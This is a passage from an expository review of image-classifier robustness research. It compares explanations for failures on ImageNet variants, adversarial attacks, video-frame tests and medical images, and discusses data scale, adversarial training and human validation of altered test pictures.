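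A lack of variety among ImageNet's photographs is the most plausible remaining explanation. The dataset may have too few pictures of small objects, cluttered rooms or chairs lying on their side. Djolonga and colleagues found some support for this in a synthetic test. They pasted 614 objects onto plain natural backgrounds at different sizes, positions and angles. Networks pre-trained on more images were less affected by all three, and the improvement was greatest for small objects.

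But the same researchers also improved the scores without adding training images. They ran networks on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet at eight image resolutions and took the best result for each. In most cases, accuracy was significantly higher than at the usual resolution. Networks usually train on randomly cropped pictures and are tested on centred ones, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing, and changing the resolution can correct this. The gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the resolution after seeing the results. Still, these gains and the improvement from cropping ImageNet-A's photographs around the object show that some of the errors came from how the pictures were presented to the network.

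An improvement from extra data therefore doesn't prove that a lack of data caused the low score. If a network misses small objects, either training it on more pictures of small objects or enlarging the test picture may help. Researchers know the viewpoint of every ObjectNet photograph, so they could run a more specific test by training two networks on the same number of photographs, with unusual viewpoints in only one of the training sets. If missing viewpoints are the cause, the network trained with unusual viewpoints should do better than the other mainly on ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints, and very little better on its ordinary ones.

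## Testing whether over-sensitivity explains a low score

With a paired test, researchers can look for over-sensitivity without retraining a network. An error is due to over-sensitivity if it meets three conditions:

1. The network classifies the reference image correctly.
2. It classifies the changed version incorrectly.
3. People give both versions the same label.

In the invented example, the network had already misclassified 170 of the 260 images it got wrong after the change. Over-sensitivity can therefore explain at most 90 of the errors, or about a third.

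When the change is small, researchers often assume the third condition instead of checking it. Zimmerli and colleagues checked it for one of their changes, a pattern of coloured shapes laid over the picture. Six people classified pictures with the pattern at several strengths, and their average accuracy was above 93% even at the strongest. Most of the objects were therefore still recognisable, so a network's failures on those objects can't be explained by the pattern hiding them.

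Meeting all three conditions shows that a prediction is brittle, but not why. Comparing two pictures can't show whether the network would have withstood the change if it had been trained on more images or in a different way.

### Can a shortage of data cause over-sensitivity?

The main objection to *DAmageNet*'s contrast is that a network may be over-sensitive because it has had too little data.

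Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, began with a puzzling result on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under the worst change an attacker can make when each pixel value may shift by up to ε. The true value may be lower than the measured one, because researchers can only try the attacks they know. After adversarial training, the network withstood attacks on almost all of its training pictures. On new pictures its robust accuracy was only 47%, although it classified about 87% of them correctly without an attack. The stability it had learned around its training pictures did not carry over to new ones. This is a failure to generalise, which *DAmageNet* associates with generalisation benchmarks.

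To find out how much data robustness requires, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simplified problem with two classes. A "picture" is a list of d numbers,

x = y · θ + σ · g.

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and θ is the centre of class +1, so −θ is the centre of class −1. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and θ · θ equals d. The last term is random noise, where g comes from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength of the noise. We set σ = c · d^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

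One labelled example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = y · x and classifies a new picture x′ by the sign of w · x′. For a new picture of class +1, w · x′ is d on average. The noise terms largely cancel, and when d is large their combined standard deviation is only about c²d. With c = 1/3, the average is about nine standard deviations above zero, so errors are extremely rare.

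An attacker can make the small effects add up by moving every coordinate by ε in the most harmful direction, which lowers w · x′ by ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. With only one example, those values are mostly noise of size σ, so w · x′ falls by about 0.8εσd. The attack succeeds once ε exceeds about 1.25/σ. Since σ grows with d, a smaller change to each pixel is enough when the picture has more pixels.

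Averaging n labelled examples reduces the noise in w to σ/√n. The attacker can then lower the score by about 0.8εσd/√n, which is less than d if n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² = c²√d, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√d, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

This rough calculation covers only one way of learning, but the main theorem covers all of them. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error of any method is close to 50%, no better than giving every picture the same label. In the proof, z is the learner's best guess of the class centre. With few examples, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract z from each picture of class +1 and add it to each picture of class −1. Given the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no method can separate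 them.

The factor √d is 28 for a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Because the constants are unknown, these figures show only how the requirement grows, not how many pictures a real network needs. The proof may also explain why DAmageNet's images, which were computed against one network, misled so many others. In the simplified problem, a single shift per class defeats every learning method given the same few examples.

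The extra data are not always necessary. In a second simplified problem, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, as in a picture with only black and white pixels. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. Linear classifiers, which don't round, still need many more. How much data is enough therefore depends on the kind of picture and the design of the classifier.

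Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of three real datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers). On each, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more pictures than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the pictures needed on MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. These results match those from both simplified problems, but neither problem resembles photographs closely enough to prove that a shortage of data is the main reason ImageNet networks are over-sensitive.

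### More pictures, but not more labels

If the objection is right, extra pictures should improve robust accuracy. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this with unlabelled pictures, which are much cheaper to collect. They divided the errors under attack into two parts. Some occur because the network misclassifies the original picture, and correcting those takes labels. The rest occur because its answer changes when the picture is altered slightly. Reducing those takes no labels, because training only has to make the network give the same answer for the original and the altered copy.

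In their simplest method, they trained an ordinary classifier on a few labelled pictures, used its guesses as labels for the others, and then applied adversarial training to everything. They also combined this with a method that compares the network's own answers before and after the change. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled ones raised it to 54.1%, which the paper reports as a gain of 21.7 points. With correct labels for all the pictures, it was 55.5%, so adding the pictures without labels gave about 94% of the gain from adding them with labels. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose from 66.0% to 84.4%, compared with 86.2% with all the labels.

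Extra data would add less than 21.7 points for a network that already has plenty. That experiment started with only 4,000 pictures and used a fairly weak attack. In a harder test, Uesato and colleagues added pictures from a large, uncurated web collection to CIFAR-10 and used the strongest attack known at the time. The best robust accuracy rose from 52.58% to 56.30%. At about the same time, three other groups independently found that unlabelled pictures help.

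This partly reverses *DAmageNet*'s contrast. Training on more ImageNet pictures did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a test of new photographs. But more pictures of the familiar kind do help with over-sensitivity, at least if they are used in adversarial training. That condition is important, because ordinary networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures still failed on most of DAmageNet.

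### How far extra data has helped

Since 2019, researchers have greatly enlarged training sets with generated data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on as many as 300 million different artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. They measured this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which counts a picture as correct only if the network withstands all four.

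More data was only one reason for the improvement, since the network was also very large. A comparison with the previous record holder helps to separate the two effects. With the same amount of computation as that network used, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more pictures, and it reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, up from 70.69%. The earlier network had been too large for its training set.

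To estimate how far this could go, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, it is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

L is the network's loss, a measure of its errors with and without an attack. N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants from the fit. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms towards zero, but E remains. E corresponds to a maximum accuracy of roughly 90%. Even with unlimited training pictures, reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

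The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data, and it applies to one family of networks on one dataset. The slow progress is easier to confirm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on the public leaderboard RobustBench is 75.28%, less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' result. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the small gain may partly reflect a lack of new entries.

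For ImageNet, the best model on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 62.12%, with changes of up to 4 levels. The highest published figure appears to be 71.0%, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used a network with a billion adjustable values and a dataset of more than a billion web images. The previous best in their comparison was 59.6%. The table uses smaller experiments to show where such gains come from. It gives robust accuracy under a somewhat weaker attack, and training length is the number of images processed, including repeats.

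| Network | Training images | Training length | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 294 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K added (13 million) | 294 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K added (13 million) | 827 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H (larger) | ImageNet-21K added (13 million) | 827 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-H (larger) | DataComp-1B added (1.3 billion) | 5.2 billion | 68.2% |

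Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the data, because they share the same network and length of training. Ten times as many different pictures added 1.4 points. But this probably understates how much data can help when combined with other changes. ViT-H beat ViT-L by only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points with the extra pictures. The larger network seems to have needed more data before its size helped much.

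Zimmerli and colleagues studied scale more broadly with their 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They fitted separate lines relating the attack success rate to the amount of training data and to the number of parameters. The rate fell by about 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

The larger models usually had more training data too (the correlation was 0.59), so each separate line includes part of the other factor's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the fall was 12.5 points for model size but less than half a point for data. By this joint estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would reduce the attack success rate by only 2 points, while the separate line for data implies more than 13. However, among models with the same CLIP design,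 those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust, so the joint estimate doesn't show that extra data is useless. It may be small partly because the datasets differed in quality. The model with the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, belongs to DINOv2, a family trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data had slightly higher rates.

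A more basic problem is that the average mixes the two kinds of benchmark. It combines colour changes, overlaid shapes and pasted objects with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which has no reference images. It also leaves out attacks that use a network's gradients to find the most harmful small change. A model could improve its average by learning to recognise more paintings while remaining as over-sensitive as before. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether more data would protect an ordinary network against the kind of change in DAmageNet.

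### Fragile patterns and errors in noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different cause. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them. These patterns are fragile, because a small change can replace the pattern typical of cats with the one typical of dogs while the picture still shows a cat.

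In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an existing network classified it as some other class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that plainly showed a cat might therefore be labelled "dog", and nearly all of the labels would have looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

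The new network got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were chosen at random. In a stricter version, each class had a fixed wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would have consistently given the wrong answer on the real test. The network trained on these labels still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the small changes contained useful information about the new labels, so they must have included patterns that also occur in real photographs.

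This is strong evidence that real but fragile patterns exist and that networks learn them. It doesn't show that all adversarial changes work this way, since a change could also exploit a quirk of one particular network. If fragile patterns do explain most adversarial changes, collecting more photographs for ordinary training is unlikely to help, because the same patterns will predict the labels in the new photographs too. This explanation is still compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result, because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, and the sturdier ones that remain may take more photographs to learn.

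Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that no special fault is needed. Suppose someone adds random noise of strength σ to every value in a picture, and a network then gets it wrong with probability p. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near the picture, the distance from the picture to the nearest error is

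r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, r is about 2.3σ. The noise itself moves the picture much further, by about σ√d, which is 388σ for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. An error that occurs only once in a hundred noisy copies is thus about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Lowering the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million increases r, the distance to the nearest error, only from 2.3σ to 4.8σ. A network would therefore have to be almost perfect in heavy noise before small adversarial changes stopped working. Ford and colleagues found that real image networks roughly follow the formula, so their nearest errors are about as far away as their error rates in noise imply.

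On this account, a test with random noise finds by chance the same errors that a test with adversarial changes finds by deliberate search. This explains why the errors lie so close to the original image, but not why models make errors on noisy images. Those errors may be related to a lack of data, since ImageNet contains few very noisy photographs. The three explanations overlap, and none of them makes "over-sensitivity" an alternative to "lack of data". A useful report of a failed robustness test would state what training was tried and how much it helped, rather than give "over-sensitivity" as the cause.

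### Changes that a network should notice

Researchers also need to test for the opposite fault, over-invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) does this with a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers from which the picture can be recovered exactly. The network uses only the first 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet class, to choose its answer. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of VGG19, an ordinary network.

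They took the 1,000 class numbers from one picture and all the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They could pair almost any visible content with any answer in this way. A different method had much the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the fault was not limited to the reversible design.

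A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this. In an artificial task, the network had to distinguish points on a small sphere from points on a larger one around it. It reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from one sphere to the other without changing its answer. A second classifier, which used the numbers that the first one ignored, did not have this weakness. The information was available, but ordinary training only requires a network to use enough of it to predict the label, not all of it.

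Whether an error counts as over-sensitivity or over-invariance can depend on the reference image. Suppose a network calls a picture of a dog a cat. If the reference is another dog that it classified correctly, the error is over-sensitivity, because the network's answer changed although the label did not. The same error is over-invariance if the reference is a correctly classified cat, because the answer stayed the same although the label changed. When the two references are equally acceptable, there is no fact about which fault the error shows. Limiting the distance between the image and its reference usually resolves this, because only one of the references will be close enough.

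The two faults become hard to separate when the limit is too generous. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a different correct label,

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that O(x + Δ) is a valid label other than O(x),

where O stands for the judgement of people. If a network keeps the same answer for all changes up to some ε larger than ε*(x), it must get at least one of them wrong. But if training protects it only up to ε*(x), it may still be over-sensitive to larger changes that leave the object intact, such as a shift. No single limit can prevent both faults if the measure of distance disagrees with people about which pictures are alike. A measure that always agreed with them would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could classify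 any picture simply by finding the closest labelled one.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, the only dataset at the time on which networks could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, they looked for the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to look more like it. They then asked people to label the results, and counted a success when at least 70% agreed on a new label. When brightness could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, this automatic method succeeded for 37% of the digits. When they altered the digits by hand within the same limit, they succeeded for 88%.

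One defended network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change within that limit could alter its correct answer. On the altered digits, it agreed with people only 60% of the time for the automatic changes and 12% for the handmade ones. Because the guarantee held, the network had to keep calling a picture a "3" after someone had turned it into a "5". Among the networks tested, those that were more robust in the usual sense disagreed with people more often. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 disagreed with people more often than networks with no defence.

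A change of 0.4 is very large, since it turns black into a medium grey and white into a only slightly lighter grey. The usual limit for ImageNet, 4 levels out of 255, is less than 0.02. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict to appear for photographs once networks can withstand larger changes, but we can't tell from their MNIST figures how serious the conflict is at today's limits.

Withstanding small changes also doesn't guarantee that a network separates classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks gave different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Exactly one of the two networks agreed with each choice, so agreement had to average 50%. The four networks used to make the pictures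 agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, so none was noticeably closer to people than the others.

The results for 17 other adversarially trained networks, which played no part in making the pictures, are more informative. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. This shows that high robust accuracy describes a network's behaviour only on images close to ordinary photographs. It doesn't demonstrate over-invariance in the strict sense, because the pictures are not slightly changed copies of other images.

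### Test images that people get wrong too

The third condition of the test, that people give both versions the same label, can fail at commonly used limits on how much a picture is altered. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team classified the altered pictures and then the originals. Their average accuracy was roughly 64% on the altered pictures, about 25 percentage points lower than on the originals.

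The researchers treated an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures (28%) were invalid. In about two fifths of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object. The invalid pictures fail the third condition, so they are not evidence of over-sensitivity, and the network may even have given the most sensible answer.

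Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set, close to the ceiling their formula predicts. They suggest that invalid pictures account for the ceiling. The match is encouraging, but it rests on three people who knew the purpose of the study and on an uncertain extrapolation. The same people also got roughly one in ten of the original CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack did not create all of the difficulty.

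The check also left out the 7,371 altered pictures that the network got right. The estimate of 90% assumes that people would classify all of them correctly. If an attack had made a horse look like a deer to people, a network that still answered "horse" would be over-invariant, but the benchmark would count its answer as correct. The true robust accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

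Other researchers also can't simply delete the same 727 pictures from the benchmark, although Bartoldson and colleagues propose a revised test set along these lines. AutoAttack computes new changes for every network, so a picture that became invalid in an attack on one network may remain clear in an attack on another. Attacks on robust networks are also more likely to fool people, so the share of invalid pictures may grow as networks improve. It is safer to draw a random sample of altered pictures for each network, including ones it got right, and have people who don't know the original labels classify them.

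## Whether a remedy for one failure helps with the other

If missing data and over-sensitivity are separate failures, a remedy for one should have little effect on the other. Training on the missing kind of picture should raise the score on a generalisation benchmark but barely change the score on a robustness benchmark. Training a model to resist small changes to a picture should mainly raise the robustness score. If either remedy improves both scores, the two failures probably have something in common.

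Whether a remedy for one failure helps with the other is hard to test because most remedies also change general accuracy. We need to know whether a remedy helps more than we would expect from that change alone. Measuring both failures on the same objects and classes also helps, and video makes this possible.

### A video test that contains both gaps

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built the test sets ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust (YouTube clips) from existing video collections. They picked one frame at random from each video, called the anchor, and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. The anchor is a new picture for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, so errors on anchors show how well the network generalises to video. The anchor is also the reference image for its neighbours, so the same videos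 can also reveal over-sensitivity.

Neighbouring frames can look quite different when the camera or the object moves fast, so four expert annotators compared 71,660 pairs, each an anchor frame and one of its neighbours. They looked at one pair at a time, because people often miss large changes when they see a whole sequence. They rejected a pair if there was significant motion or change in background or blur, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They then reviewed the rejected and doubtful pairs together and kept a pair only if a strict majority found the two frames similar. About 81% of the pairs passed, leaving 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 neighbours each.

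The score, pm-k, stands for "plus or minus k frames":

acc(pm-k) = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ) over all b in Nₖ(aᵢ).

N is the number of anchors, yᵢ is the correct label of anchor aᵢ, and Nₖ(aᵢ) is the set of approved frames within k frames of it. L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. This is worst-case accuracy with the approved frames as the versions, so one wrong frame makes the whole video count as wrong. The score pm-0 is plain accuracy on the anchors, and the worst-frame drop is pm-0 minus pm-10.

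Taking the worst frame makes the test much stricter. In a similar study, Gu and colleagues found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, but they looked at one distance at a time. Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 and 10 points on their two sets. Little of this comes from frames that look different, since the human review reduced the drop for a ResNet-152 by less than two points on each set.

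### What training on video changed

Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on video frames (continued training them on the frames) to supply the missing kind of picture. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The last two rows are calculated from the published accuracies.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, before | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, after | YTBB-Robust, before | YTBB-Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
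| Accuracy on anchors | 67.5% | 80.8% | 57.0% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy on worst frames | 52.5% | 65.7% | 43.8% | 82.0% |
| Worst-frame drop | 15.0 points | 15.1 points | 13.2 points | 9.4 points |
| Share of correct anchors lost | 22% | 19% | 23% | 10% |
| Errors on worst frames relative to anchors | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the drop in points suggests that the two failures are separate. Accuracy on the anchors rose by 13 points, but the worst-frame drop hardly changed. This is surprising because the new data included every frame of the training videos, so the network trained on many nearly identical frames with the same label. On YTBB-Robust, however, the drop fell by 3.8 points, so the new data seem to have helped with over-sensitivity too.

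The share of correct anchors lost is the attack success rate applied to video, calculated here as the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy on the anchors. This calculation is exact if each anchor is included among its own frames, as the name pm-0 suggests, because no gains can then offset the losses. By this measure, fine-tuning reduced failures slightly on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and by more than half on YTBB-Robust.

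The conclusion reverses if we count errors instead. Before fine-tuning, the network made 1.3 times as many errors on the worst frames of YTBB-Robust as on the anchors. Afterwards it made 2.1 times as many, because it made so few errors on the anchors.

The share lost is the most useful of these measures for judging how often a correct answer will flicker, but it doesn't show whether training on video did anything beyond raising accuracy. To find out, we need to compare against an equally accurate network that wasn't trained on video. NASNet-A-Large is a close match on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where it scored 77.6% on the anchors and lost 20% of its correct ones. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 lost 19%, so its higher accuracy alone could explain the improvement. We can't make this comparison on YTBB-Robust, because the best network without fine-tuning scored only 65.2% on the anchors.

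ResNet-50 is also the least favourable case for fine-tuning on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. For the three other networks that can be compared before and after fine-tuning, the drop shrank by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.7 points. On YTBB-Robust, the drop shrank for seven of eight networks and grew for AlexNet. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 anchors, so the 95% interval around a 15-point drop extends about two points either way, and chance could explain the smaller changes.

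Fine-tuning also taught the networks a new list of classes, since the video sets use broader ones than ImageNet. To check whether this mattered, Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's photographs using the 30 video classes from the start. Fine-tuning still raised its accuracy on the anchors from 61.0% to 77.8%, so the new images themselves helped. But its worst-frame drop grew from about 16 points to 17.9.

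### Training on altered pictures

The opposite remedy is to train on slightly changed pictures. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with JPEG compression, which leaves faint blocky marks, raised accuracy on the YTBB-Robust anchors from 57.0% to 62.3%, but it also increased the worst-frame drop from 13.2 to 16.6 points. The training helped with new pictures but did not reduce sensitivity to small differences between nearly identical ones. The altered photographs probably supplied a kind of picture that ImageNet lacked, since YouTube clips are heavily compressed. A method that looks like a remedy for over-sensitivity can therefore work by filling a gap in the data.

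Adversarial training reduced the worst-frame drop but substantially lowered accuracy. Shankar and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101, the most robust ImageNet network at the time. Its drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was about 3 percentage points smaller than that of ordinary networks with similar accuracy. However, it classified only 54.3% of the anchor frames correctly, while an ordinary ResNeXt-101 got 57.2% even on the worst frames. The ordinary network was therefore the better choice for getting every frame right.

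Taori and colleagues found the same pattern among their 204 networks. On the worst frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness (accuracy beyond what their standard accuracy predicts) of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Yet adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on those frames, respectively, than ResNet-50 itself.

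One network in the study, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on the worst frames (2.4 and 7.4 points). It learned from 300 million extra images through self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions about unlabelled images. It also had positive effective robustness on new photographs. This is the best sign in the study that one remedy can help with both failures, but the network differs from the others in size, data and training method, so we can't tell which was responsible.

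### Do the same networks do well on both?

Another way to look for a common cause is to check whether networks that withstand altered images also do unusually well on new photographs. Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness on each kind of test and correlated the results, leaving out ordinary networks. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the replica of ImageNet's test set, had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attacks and 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, which means that one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other in the case of corruptions.

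The table gives results for more tests, calculated slightly differently. Where there are two numbers, the first is for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and the second for YTBB-Robust.

| Test with unmodified images | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Video anchors | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.35 |
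| Worst video frames | 0.65, 0.52 | 0.84, 0.70 |

The right-hand column is good evidence for *DAmageNet*'s contrast. An attack computes its changes, while the changes between video frames come from a moving camera or object, but both produce near copies of a picture that the network may already get right. Robustness to one strongly predicts robustness to the other, but it doesn't usefully predict performance on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. How close a test image is to its reference therefore seems to matter more than whether someone altered it.

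The high correlations come largely from the adversarially trained networks, which form a separate group, so they may be weak evidence about differences among other networks. A correlation also doesn't show that a remedy for one failure will help with the other. One network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. On video it still lost 18%, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

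Averaging over corruptions also hides large differences between them. Robustness to fog had a correlation of about −0.6 with robustness on the worst video frames, while the correlation for JPEG compression was as high as 0.8 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. ImageNet-C's average includes both corruptions, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of either failure.

### When the remedy does carry over

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the idea that training on artificially altered pictures can't help with natural differences. They tested two such methods, the first of which, AugMix, combines simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. The second, DeepAugment, passes the picture through a network that normally reproduces or sharpens images, and alters that network's internal values so that the result is distorted but recognisable.

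With both methods, ResNet-50's error rate on the renditions in ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary images of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many labelled images, reduced the error on ImageNet-R only to 62.8%. Adding distorted copies of photographs already in the training set therefore helped more with renditions than adding millions of new photographs.

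Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that improved scores on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions improved scores on these too.

But the methods helped little or not at all on two other tests. The researchers trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. ResNet-50's error rate was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. The best training method reduced the French figure only to 55.4%, and the others raised it. On pictures of clothes at unfamiliar sizes and angles, no method helped more than its effect on ordinary accuracy would predict.

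The researchers' explanation is that ordinary networks rely heavily on surface texture, which renditions change. Distorting the training pictures makes texture less reliable, so a network has to learn more from shape. French storefronts differ from American ones in their architecture, and distorting pictures of American storefronts does not show a network what French ones look like. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how much each network relied on shape.

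Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Taori and colleagues less than it seems. Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment networks to their own comparison and found an effective robustness of up to 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Both groups' figures show that these methods help with some new pictures and not with others. Hendrycks and colleagues refuted only the strong claim that the methods never help.

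The benefits of adversarial training can also carry over to renditions. An adversarially trained network with extra components to reduce noise in its internal responses had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R. Unlike most adversarially trained networks, it was also more accurate there than its ordinary counterpart, by 5.7 points. This is plausibly because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, which may be absent from a cartoon. However, the extra components may also have contributed. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose error rate on ImageNet-R was 68.6%, nearly five points higher than that of the ordinary version.

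Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a theory of why the effect can go either way. They consider data with two features. The core feature always matches the label, and the misleading feature only usually does, like a watery background in photographs of water birds. A simple classifier gives the misleading feature a weight of τ relative to the core one. When the two features conflict, its accuracy is

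Φ( (m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) ).

Here m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the core and misleading features separate the classes, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If m₁ and m₂ are both 4, a classifier with τ = 0.5 gets 81% of the conflicting cases right. Lowering τ to 0.2 raises this to 94%, while accuracy on the cases where the features agree stays above 99%. Training on adversarial changes helps with a shift in the data if it lowers τ and hurts if it raises τ.

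Earlier work found that adversarial training mainly did harm. Wang and colleagues show that when the attack can change each value only by a limited amount, this training can help if the misleading feature is only moderately reliable. It can help even when that feature is highly reliable, provided the core feature is easier to learn. They checked this on artificial numerical data. The theory explains why results differ, but m₁ and m₂ are hard to measure for real photographs, so it does not predict which networks will benefit.

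### Both properties in medical images

Few studies deliberately measure both generalisation and robustness in the same models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) does so for histopathology, the examination of diseased tissue under a microscope. It compares two ordinary ResNets with twelve foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks.

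To test robustness, they altered the images in eleven ways, including noise, blur, rotation and changes in the tissue stain, and searched for the most harmful version at each strength. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased sample higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. A model's robustness score is its AUC averaged over all strengths.

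To test generalisation, they grouped similar images into five clusters, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so that the test images were unlike the training images. This lowered the AUC by an average of 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the dataset, compared with an ordinary random split. The largest loss is partly an artefact, because the ordinary split of that dataset has tissue from the same patients in both the training and test sets, which makes the starting score too high.

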